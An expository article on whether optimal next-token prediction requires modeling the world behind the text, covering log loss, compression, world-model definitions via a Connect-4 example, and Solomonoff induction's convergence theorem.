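# Whether optimal next-token prediction requires modeling the world that generated the text

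## What an optimal predictor is, and what "modeling the world" can mean

Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each token that could come next in a sequence, given the tokens so far. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly by doing this task. A training program runs through a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "sun".

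The Earth's orbit is a fact about the solar system, but a language model has only processed text. Researchers disagree about whether a system that predicted the next token perfectly would have to contain a model of the solar system, or of whatever else gave rise to the text.

### The claim and the objections to it

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that a system can predict the next token well only if it understands "the underlying reality" behind it. He reasoned that text has statistical regularities, and that to compress them, or describe them briefly, a system has to understand what in the world creates them. People create them, out of thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he argued that a good enough predictor could deduce all of these from the text. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes him as calling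 text "a projection of the world" on another occasion.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from the results of their own actions), rejected the idea in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that language models mimic people but don't have a model of the world as people do, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Benzon (2024), in *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, objects more specifically that Sutskever conflates the minds that produce the text with the world those minds think about. The two can differ. For example, a model predicting flat-earthers' posts does well by assigning high probability to false sentences about the Earth.

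Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) state the objection more formally in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. A sequence model fits a probability distribution over observations, which here are tokens. A world model, as they use the term, describes how hidden states of an environment change. Text is a partial and lossy record of such states, and several different states can produce the same words, so more text may not reveal which state produced them.

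### What the best possible predictor does

A prefix is the sequence of tokens seen so far. The conditional probability of a token after a prefix is the probability that a text begins with the prefix plus that token, divided by the probability that a text begins with the prefix. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives this definition for continuations of any length. If 8 texts in 1,000 begin with a prefix, and 6 of those 8 continue with "sun", the conditional probability of "sun" is 0.75. If no text begins with the prefix, the division is by zero and the conditional probability is undefined.

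Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a text gives back the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule:

P(x₁x₂x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁x₂)

Longer texts add more factors, and the last factor is the probability that the text stops there. A predictor that gives the correct next-token probabilities at every prefix therefore gives the correct probability for every sentence, proof and novel the source can produce. Its one-token predictions together determine the probability of every longer continuation, so the common complaint that such a system looks only one token ahead fails for an optimal predictor.

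Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that arbitrarily chosen next-token probabilities may not define a distribution over finite texts. In their example, a coin that lands heads on the first toss keeps landing heads forever, so half of the probability goes to an infinite sequence. The true conditional probabilities of a source whose texts all end do not have this problem.

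Training scores the predictor by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives one bit, one quarter gives two bits, and zero gives an infinite loss.

Take a single prefix. Write p(a) for the true conditional probability of token a, and q(a) for the probability the predictor gives it. The loss on token a is log₂(1/q(a)), which equals log₂(1/p(a)) + log₂(p(a)/q(a)). Weighting by p(a) and adding over all tokens gives

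expected loss = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)) + Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/q(a))

The sum on the left is the entropy of the source at that prefix, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictor from the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(a) = p(a) for every token. The loss over whole texts is the sum of these amounts over all prefixes, with each prefix weighted by how often it occurs. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the divergence "excess entropy". A better predictor could remove this part of the loss but not the entropy, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies with the loss of the best possible predictor.

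As a small example, a source has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and produces texts two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. After A, the next token is equally likely to be A or B, and after B it is always A. By the chain rule, AA and AB each have probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, BA has probability 1/4, and BB has probability 0. A crude predictor for this source gives A and B probability 1/2 each, whatever the prefix.

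| Prefix | How often it occurs | True probabilities of A and B | Entropy (bits) | Divergence of the crude predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (start of text) | 1 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| weighted sum | | | 1.561 | 0.439 |

The crude predictor loses an average of 2 bits per text, 0.439 bits more than the minimum possible average of 1.561 bits. A predictor reaches that minimum only by giving the true conditional probabilities in all three rows.

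Now let every text end with a third token, which is always A. The entropy stays at 1.561 bits because the new token is fully predictable. The prefix BB still never occurs. Suppose two predictors match the source everywhere else, but after BB one gives A probability 1 and the other gives B probability 1. Both have the minimum loss. An optimal predictor under log loss is one whose predictions equal the true conditional probabilities at every prefix that occurs with positive probability. This definition does not constrain predictions at prefixes the source never produces, which matters when a model is tested on such prefixes.

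The optimal predictor also depends on how much of the text it can use. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines a separate best predictor, with its own minimum loss, for each length of visible context. In the small source above, a predictor that cannot see the first token does best on the second by giving A a probability of 5/8. It loses 0.954 bits on that token on average, while a predictor that uses the first token loses 0.75.

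For human language, the true probabilities are an idealization that nobody can write down. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* points out that a model's loss on a given word does not reveal how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true conditional probabilities are the optimum, but rules out reaching them in practice because of limits on optimization, data and what a network can express. A result about optimal predictors therefore applies to a trained network only if it also holds for predictors that are close to optimal.

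A predictor whose loss is close to the source's entropy is close to the source's distribution only on average. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) gives the identity for whole sequences, in which the gap per token between a model's loss and the source's entropy equals the divergence between their distributions over texts, divided by the length of the text. The gap can be small even if the predictor makes large errors after rare prefixes. If a prefix occurs at one position in a million and the predictor's divergence there is 10 bits, the average rises by only 0.00001 bits per token.

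### Three things that "a world model" names

The meaning of "modeling the world" is even less settled. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) contrasts systems that learn the statistics of space and time with language models, which learn the statistics of text. Under that usage, a text predictor is by definition not a world model. Three meanings matter for the dispute about next-token prediction, and the example of a board game known only from its move lists shows how they differ.

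The game is cumulative Connect-4, from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Two players take turns dropping disks into a vertical grid with seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. Each game is written as a list of numbers from 1 to 7, which give the column of each move. The predictor is trained only on these lists, not on the grid itself. The state that determines which moves are legal is the number of disks in each column.

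In one sense, a predictor has a world model if it gives correct continuations in every situation. Vafa and colleagues use this sense when they say that a model has recovered a game if, after any legal sequence of moves, the continuations it can generate are exactly the legal ones. Matching the probabilities of those continuations would be a stronger requirement. Because the test concerns only outputs, a giant table with one entry for every legal sequence would pass it.

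Many researchers would not call that table a model of anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this point in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* with tic-tac-toe, where a program could predict the next board perfectly by looking up each move sequence. They instead require an internal record of the current state. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that the same kind of function cannot compute that state directly from the input or from the output, and that the record affects the network's later computation. In Connect-4, the record would be the seven column counts.

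A state record does not guarantee correct continuations. A network could hold all seven column counts and still give some probability to a move into a full column, because other parts of its computation outweigh the record. The record may also cover only some inputs. Li and colleagues expect world models in general-purpose systems to hold for some contexts and fail for others.

In the remaining sense, modeling the world means modeling the mechanism that changes its state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of the state transitions of the physical world, built with finite computing resources. Zhu's formal framework uses one distribution for the next state given the current state and an action, and another for the observation given the state. In Connect-4, the mechanism is the rule that a move in a column raises that column's count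 by one unless the column is full. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism out of their definition. A program could apply the rule correctly and still give wrong continuations if it started each game with a disk wrongly recorded in column 3.

Mechanisms can also be graded. Mitchell reports a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that runs from a lookup table to a map, then an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets), and finally a simulator. The orrery shows where the planets will be next month, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, which a gravitational simulator can calculate.

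Move lists also don't determine the physical process that produced them. A clerk who puts balls into seven bins of limited size and writes down the bin number each time could produce the same lists with the same probabilities. A predictor with the right counts and the right rule for updating them would have no basis for deciding whether disks or balls produced the lists. This is a small, checkable case of the ambiguity that Alaswad and colleagues describe for language in general.

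Sutskever's "underlying reality" fits the mechanism sense best, but his phrase "compressed, abstract, usable representation", which Mitchell also quotes, could equally describe a state record. Sutton's demand that a world model should let us predict what would happen concerns the mechanism.

### Entailment and tendency

The word "requires" has two meanings as well. It can mean logical entailment, so that any optimal predictor, however it came about, contains a world model. The tic-tac-toe table is a counterexample that refutes this claim for state records and mechanisms. "Requires" can also mean that networks of the usual design, trained on the usual data, tend to end up with a world model because that is the easiest way for them to predict well. The table doesn't refute this second claim, because no training run will build such a table for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,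 a table of all ten-token prefixes would need about 10⁴⁷ entries.

Many writers do not say which of the two claims they mean. Patel suggested to Sutton that to emulate the text of the internet "you would have to build a world model", which sounds like entailment, but he then appealed to how good current models seem to be, which is evidence of a tendency. Zhu keeps to the weaker claim. He writes that next-token prediction was not designed to teach a system how environments change, but that a model may pick up such knowledge incidentally because text is full of events and their consequences. Alaswad and colleagues deny the entailment because nothing in the training objective forces a network's internal structure to follow the real transitions, but they grant that such structure sometimes appears.

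They also report an experiment with a game they specified in ordinary language. Agents trained directly on the game's states won about 79 percent of the time, while language models working from text won 11 percent. This result bears on whether next-token predictors tend to model the world, but hardly on whether optimal prediction requires it, because the agents did not have to infer the state from text and no one had shown that the language models were anywhere near optimal predictors of that game.

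Log loss alone thus yields correct probabilities on the texts that occur. To get from there to a world model, the argument draws on further premises, and its different versions draw on different ones:

- A predictor that gives text high probability amounts to a short description of it, and the shortest description of a text contains the process that produced it.
- To predict the future correctly, a system must keep track of the state of that process.
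- Correct or nearly correct predictions on the prefixes that occur carry over to those that do not.
- The text leaves only one process, or one simplest process, that could have produced it.
- Predictors with limited data and computation come close enough to the optimum for any of this to apply to them.

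## The argument from compression

Lossless compression writes a text in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore it exactly. Any next-token predictor can be used to compress text this way, and the number of bits required is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss on the text. Some people use this link to argue for world models, claiming that the shortest description of human writing has to include a description of the world people write about.

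### How a predictor compresses text

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The sender starts with the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C and the message is BAC:

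| Prefix | Probabilities of A, B and C | Actual token | Segment kept | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.737 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A | 0.5 to 0.68 | 0.737 |
| BA | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | C | 0.59 to 0.68 | 1.000 |
| total | | | | 3.474 |

The sender then finds the shortest binary string whose range lies entirely inside the last segment. The string 10011, read as the start of a binary fraction, covers the numbers from 0.59375 to 0.625, which fits. No four-digit string fits, so the message takes five bits.

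The receiver has the same predictor and repeats the divisions. The number lies in B's part of the line, so the first token is B. The receiver then uses the predictor to get the probabilities after B, finds the number in A's part, and continues. With real text, the receiver stops when it decodes an end-of-text token.

The last segment has a width of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole message. The total log loss is log₂(1/0.09), or 3.474 bits. A segment of any width contains a binary stretch at least a quarter as wide, so the code is never more than two bits longer than the total log loss. Each message has at most two extra bits in total, which don't matter over a whole book. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) adds that rounding errors on real computers lengthen the code by a negligible amount.

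Training a network to lower its log loss therefore also trains it to compress. Conversely, any compressor can be used to predict the next token. One can append each candidate token to the prefix and measure how many bits it adds to the compressed file; a token that adds k bits gets probability 2⁻ᵏ. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip this way to continue half-finished images, with noisy results.

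### How far English compresses

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess a passage letter by letter, and the subject got 89 of 129 letters right at the first attempt. Shannon pointed out that a sender could replace each of those 89 letters with a dash without losing information, provided the receiver had an exact twin of the subject who would make the same guesses. From the number of guesses a subject needed after seeing about 100 letters, he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) were equally likely. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, later narrowed the estimate to 1.1 bits or less. He also stated an early form of the argument from compression, that predicting text as well as a person does is equivalent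 to solving artificial intelligence.

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of their original size, or 0.66 bits per byte, not counting the size of the model itself. Gzip compressed the same text to 32.3 percent. Chinchilla also compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them, though it was trained mainly on text.

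Newer measurements are similar. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss equivalent to 3.69 bits per token, or roughly one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses a statistical estimator without a language model and reports 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5.

Additional context keeps improving prediction well beyond the 100 or so letters at which Shannon thought the entropy levels off. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four open models on several kinds of text. They found that the bits per character keep falling as context grows to about 10,000 characters on web pages and Wikipedia, but seem to level off on poetry. They estimate that, if the decline comes from the models identifying a text's subject and style ever more precisely,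 less than half a bit per character remains once these are known.

### The last bits

The step from compression to a world model needs three premises:

1. Text contains regularities that the world causes.
2. Once a predictor has exhausted spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can save further bits only by exploiting those regularities.
3. A predictor that exploits all of them represents their causes.

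Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, explains the second premise in stages. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 bits short samples sound human. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits. He writes that "the last bits are deepest" because the remaining gap between the model and people comes from errors about things such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak.

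Sutskever illustrated the same idea in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. He said good compression "must extract all the hidden secrets" in the data.

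In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. They argue that predicting the answer means predicting the professor's silent thoughts about physics. If the answer is new, the predictor can't recall it, so it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

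Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but still had doubts about it. He worried that a model might need more text than exists to distinguish subtle regularities from noise, or that it might use its capacity to learn more and more literal facts and never learn to reason. He came to accept the thesis because GPT-3 worked so well. That success is evidence about what trained networks tend to do, but it neither supports nor weakens the logical claim.

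### What a small saving is worth

Gwern's own example shows how small the late savings are. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, a model that guesses between "he" and "she" needs one more bit to encode the pronoun than a model that knows the right one. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 0.014 bits per character, and most sentences pose no such problem.

Rarer knowledge reduces the average loss even less. Suppose a fact raises the probability of the right token from 50 to 99 percent, but matters at only one token in 10,000. It saves log₂(0.99/0.5) = 0.99 bits at that token, or about 0.0001 bits per token on average. If a model with the fact scored the 3.69 bits per token given in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, a model without it would score 3.6901. A model could lack a thousand such facts and lose only 0.1 bits per token, which better prediction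 of punctuation might offset. Knowing the culprit's name saves even less. With eight equally likely suspects it saves 3 bits, which is 0.00003 bits per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens.

An exactly optimal predictor must by definition reflect every fact of this kind, however few bits it saves. For a network in training, the average saving per token understates how strongly training favors learning such a fact. In a trillion tokens, the fact in the example comes up 100 million times, and each time the training program adjusts the network to reduce an avoidable error. The total saving is about 100 million bits, far more than it takes to write the fact down.

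It is harder to settle whether the last bits are *deep*, because they come from rare material, much of which is shallow. In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, Jian Li describes experiments with artificial biographies of 400,000 people, in which networks learned the sentence patterns at every frequency but learned the more frequent facts first. By that pattern, the late savings in ordinary text would include the birthplaces of thousands of obscure people, which require storage but no reasoning. Gwern argues that a general rule covers many rare cases at once. A network may memorize tens of thousands of sums more easily than it learns to add, but it can't memorize all the sums on the internet, so at some point addition becomes the easier way to predict them. This is plausible for arithmetic but doesn't apply to birthplaces, and nobody has measured how many of the remaining bits come from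 general rules and how many from isolated facts.

Scheibner and colleagues provide some evidence on the order of learning. In a model they trained, predictions from short contexts neared their final quality early, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly, which fits Gwern's stages. But models that agreed almost perfectly at contexts beyond 1,000 characters differed markedly at contexts below 100. A model can evidently do well with long contexts while still missing some of the spelling and grammar that, on Gwern's account, it should have finished learning first.

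Human prediction loss is not a clear threshold either. Chinchilla's 0.66 bits per byte on the Wikipedia file is already below Gwern's human figure of 0.7, but that file includes repetitive markup, whereas Shannon's subjects guessed plain prose from a biography of Jefferson. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia and may have contained some of the same passages.

### The lookup table and the price of the model

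Memorization of this kind challenges the third premise, because a predictor can exploit a regularity without representing its cause. In the extreme case, a lookup table stores an entire corpus and assigns probability 1 to each next token. Its log loss on that corpus is zero, which is lower than any model of the world could achieve, even though the table contains only the text.

The standard reply is that the table has not compressed anything, because the receiver needs the table too. A two-part code counts both pieces: the bits that describe the model, plus the bits that describe the data with the model's help. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the total as

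K(p) − log₂ p(D)

Here p is the model, D is the data, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes p. The second term is the total log loss. For the lookup table, the second term is zero, but the first is about the length of a compressed copy of the corpus, so the table does not shorten the total description.

The billion-byte Wikipedia file shows how much this changes the ranking. The figures for the real compressors come from Delétang and colleagues, converted to megabytes:

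| Compressor | Compressed text | Model or program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (the uncompressed file itself) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| gzip | 323 | less than 1 | 323 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 170 | 7 | 177 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 83 | 140,000 | 140,083 |

By this count Chinchilla is 140 times worse than the lookup table. But the model's parameters add a fixed number of bytes, while the number of bytes saved grows with the amount of text. If both networks kept compressing more text of the same kind at their current rates, Chinchilla would overtake the small network at about 1.6 million megabytes. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree on whether the parameters should count at all. Ruling out memorization requires either counting them or testing the model on text it has never seen.

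Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) sets out the procedure for a language model:

1. The sender transmits the training program, which also fixes the network's starting parameters.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network. The receiver, who has the same network, decodes it.
3. Both sides train their copies on that batch, which leaves them with identical networks again.
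4. The sender encodes the next batch with the updated network, and the two repeat the cycle to the end of the corpus.

The total code length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the network's losses on each batch, measured before it trains on that batch. This sum is the area under the training loss curve. The receiver ends up with the trained network without the sender having to transmit it. The code gets shorter only when what the network learns from earlier text helps it predict later text. Memorizing a passage doesn't help unless the passage recurs, because the network incurs the full loss on it the first time. Elmoznino and colleagues add that the training program must count towards the total, since otherwise someone could hide the corpus in it.

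Large networks score much better on this measure, because a training program is tiny compared with the parameters it produces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses the same loss curve to estimate how much structure a network has absorbed. The rough estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. For a file of random passwords, the loss is high but the curve is flat, because the file contains nothing to learn.

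Both codes therefore rule out the lookup table. They show that a model with a short total description has found recurring regularities, but not what kind. *StateSMix* (2026) lists results on the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file. CMIX, which blends thousands of simple statistical predictors with a small neural network, reaches about 1.17 bits per byte. NNCP, which trains a transformer (the network design behind current language models) as it compresses, reaches 1.19. Anyone who infers a world model from the second figure would have to infer one from the first. A defender of the argument can reply that the savings that matter come below these figures, and the best language models do go lower, but then the evidence for a world model has to come from something other than the bit count. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026)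 similarly argues that good prediction is compatible with a search through the programs that could have generated the data, but is not enough to show that such a search is happening.

### Regularities of text and regularities of the world

The first premise is that the world causes the regularities in text. It does cause many of them, but nearly always through a writer. In the detective novel, the writer is the only cause, since no murder took place. A predictor can improve its guess at the culprit by learning that novelists rarely make the first suspect guilty. If that raises the probability it assigns to the culprit from one in eight to one in four, it saves one of the three bits needed to encode the name. If the clues determine the culprit, an optimal predictor must also save the other two bits, which requires computing something equivalent to following the clues. It then tracks the plot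 as the novelist constructed it.

The physics professor is a better case for the argument, because physics constrains what a competent professor will say. But the predictor's target is still the professor's answer, mistakes included, as it was with the flat-earthers' posts. The predictor therefore has to model the professor's understanding of physics, which is a good guide to real physics only as far as the professor is right. And if the transcript leaves open which of three approaches the professor has in mind, the optimal predictor spreads its probability over all three, so it can reach the minimum loss without knowing which one it is.

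A corpus of physics writing that ended in 1880 would separate modeling the writers' beliefs from modeling the world. Physicists of the time believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and the best compressor of their writings would have to reproduce that belief in detail. The corpus would also contain measurements that nobody could yet explain, including the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula with a single constant that gives these wavelengths, and for a long enough list of them, the formula takes fewer bits than the numbers do. A very good compressor of the 1880 corpus might therefore contain a law of nature that none of the writers knew. That would not give it a model of the hydrogen atom, because Balmer's formula doesn't describe electrons or energy levels. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which explained the formula,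 came only in 1913.

Physicists got from the formula to the atom partly by running new experiments, and Jian Li bases his main objection on that kind of activity. He accepts that compression explains how a system draws conclusions from data it already has, but he thinks it does not explain what would lead a system to explore the physical world and collect the missing data.

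## Solomonoff induction and what its convergence theorem proves

The argument from compression concerns the shortest description of existing text, whereas Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, uses short descriptions to predict what comes next. It considers every program that could have produced the text so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. A theorem guarantees that these predictions converge to the true probabilities if the source is computable. Solomonoff induction therefore seems to provide what the argument for world models needs, since it bases its predictions on processes that could have generated the text.

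### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because very few such strings can be printed by a program much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

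The value of K depends on the machine, but only up to an additive constant. If machine U has an interpreter for machine V's programs, then any string's K on U is at most its K on V plus the length of the interpreter.

No program can compute the complexity K of every string. The notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives a short proof. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to search all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds the second program's own length. But a string's complexity can't exceed the length of a program that prints it, which is a contradiction.

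The definition extends from strings to sources. A measure μ, which is a probability distribution over infinite sequences, is computable if a program can calculate its values to any accuracy. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program.

### The universal mixture

Imagine feeding a universal machine random coin flips as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, where l stands for ℓ. The universal mixture M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

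M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only three programs fit them, with lengths of 5, 7 and 8 bits. Their weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/256, a ratio of 8:2:1. If the shortest program prints 0 next and the other two print 1, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 8/11. If a 0 then appears, only the shortest program still fits.

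Some programs stop printing after x, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function with this shortfall a semimeasure. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) gives the normalized version, whose predicted probabilities add up to 1.

As Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, M also equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted sum over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Each semimeasure ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Every computable measure μ is among them, and dropping all the other terms from the sum leaves

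M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance. For example, if K(μ) is 10 bits, M gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that μ gives it. (The constant factor is left out here and below.)

Taking logarithms turns dominance into a bound on log loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives this bound for mixtures in general. On any string, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most the logarithm of one over the weight of μ. Here that logarithm is K(μ) bits, so if K(μ) is 1,000 bits and the text is a million bits long, the excess is at most 0.001 bits per bit of text.

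### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's theorem concerns binary sequences drawn at random from a computable measure μ. Let Mₜ and μₜ be the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0 at position t, after the bits so far. Then

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The sum runs over all positions of an infinite sequence, and E is the average over sequences from μ. The proof is short:

1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) × ln 2 for every string x of n bits.
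2. Averaged over strings from μ, the left side becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from μ, measured with natural logarithms.
3. The chain rule splits this divergence into n parts, one for each position.
4. For a choice between two outcomes, the divergence is at least 2(Mₜ − μₜ)², a result known as Pinsker's inequality. Twice the sum of expected squared errors is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2. The bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

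If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the sum of expected squared errors is at most 346.6. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, which limits how many such errors are possible:

| Size of error in the predicted probability | Expected number over the whole infinite sequence, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1,386 |
| 0.1 or more | 34,657 |
| 0.01 or more | 3,465,736 |

Hutter also shows that in a single run, the chance of more than about 3.5 million errors of 0.1 or more is below 1 percent. He points out that the theorem does not determine when the errors occur, so even a billion accurate predictions do not rule out a large error at the next position.

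The convergence also extends beyond the next bit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that M "merges strongly" with every computable measure μ. This means that on sequences drawn from μ, M's probabilities for all events in the infinite future approach the true ones.

For human text, nobody knows K(μ), or whether a computable μ exists. The bound is useful only if the text is much longer than the description of its source. If the description and all available text were each 10¹³ bits long, the bound would allow an excess loss of one bit per bit of text, which is the entire loss of a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

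### Programs that share the weight

M includes the program for the true source before it has processed any data. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes M as a weighted combination of the predictions of all the semimeasures in the class. In that sense M contains a model of our world if our world is computable, but it also contains a model of every other computable world. Containing the right program therefore doesn't show that M has learned anything. If the weight moved to the right program as the text grew longer, that would be better evidence of learning.

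The theorem does not show that optimal prediction requires modeling the world that generated the text. Observed bits lower a program's share of the weight only if other programs predicted those bits better, so two programs with identical output keep the same ratio of weights forever. In the Connect-4 example, the same move lists could come from players dropping disks or from a clerk putting balls into bins. If the program that describes disks takes 200 bits and the one that describes balls takes 210, the disk program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the ball program, and that ratio is the same after a billion games. A machine with built-in instructions for balls and bins could reverse the ratio, and M's predictions would still converge.

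Sterkenburg goes further and questions whether the theorem depends on the preference for short programs. The proof needs dominance, and any mixture that gives every computable measure positive weight has that property. A 20-bit penalty on the disk program would raise the error bound by about 7 and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. He also shows that replacing the fair coin flips in the definition of M with any of many other random sources gives the same class of universal mixtures.

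M's predictions also depend on programs longer than the shortest one. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that counting only the shortest program for each output changes the output's weight by no more than a constant factor. But a next-bit prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and a factor of two in each can change the ratio fourfold. Hutter warns that the two methods can differ greatly in how well they predict, because shortest-program weights do not obey the chain rule that the proof relies on.

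### Rare and impossible prefixes

The theorem averages over sequences from μ, so it permits large relative errors about rare events. Hutter gives an example with two sources that produce almost only zeros. The probability of a 1 at position t is 1/(2t³) in the true source and 1/(2t²) in the rival source. About 45 percent of runs from the true source never contain a 1.

Suppose a mixture gives both sources equal weight at the start. After 999 zeros, the true probability of a 1 is 5 in 10 billion, while the mixture gives it about 2,200 in 10 billion, over 400 times the true value. The squared error is negligible. But if a 1 did appear, it would shift the odds to about 800 to 1 in favor of the wrong source, and the mixture would base its later predictions almost entirely on that source.

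The true source's program has no influence on M's predictions after a prefix that the source can never produce. As Sterkenburg notes, a predictor drops out of the mixture once something happens that it gave probability zero. Suppose M has processed a million legal games of Connect-4 and someone then adds a move into a full column. The program that generates only legal games gave that move probability zero, so M's next prediction comes entirely from other programs.

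Some of those programs will be similar to the true one. "Play legally, except for one error at this position" takes only slightly more bits, so M might well continue sensibly. But one such program ignores the illegal disk, another puts it on top of the column, and a third ends the game. Their relative weights depend on the machine, and the legal games contain no evidence for choosing between them. The theorem doesn't settle what would follow an event that the source never produces.

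For some universal mixtures, predictions can fail to converge even on a sequence that counts as typical of the source. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) cites an example in which the source is computable and the sequence passes every computable test of randomness for that source. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such sequences have a combined probability of zero.

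### Simple rules inside complicated text

Knowledge of the world usually determines only some of the tokens in a text, and the rest depend on the writer's choices. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) studies a simple case, a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 in which every second bit copies the one before it. The first bit of each pair need not follow any computable rule. On some of these sequences, the probability that M assigns to the copied bit does not converge to 1, although it does for the normalized version of M.

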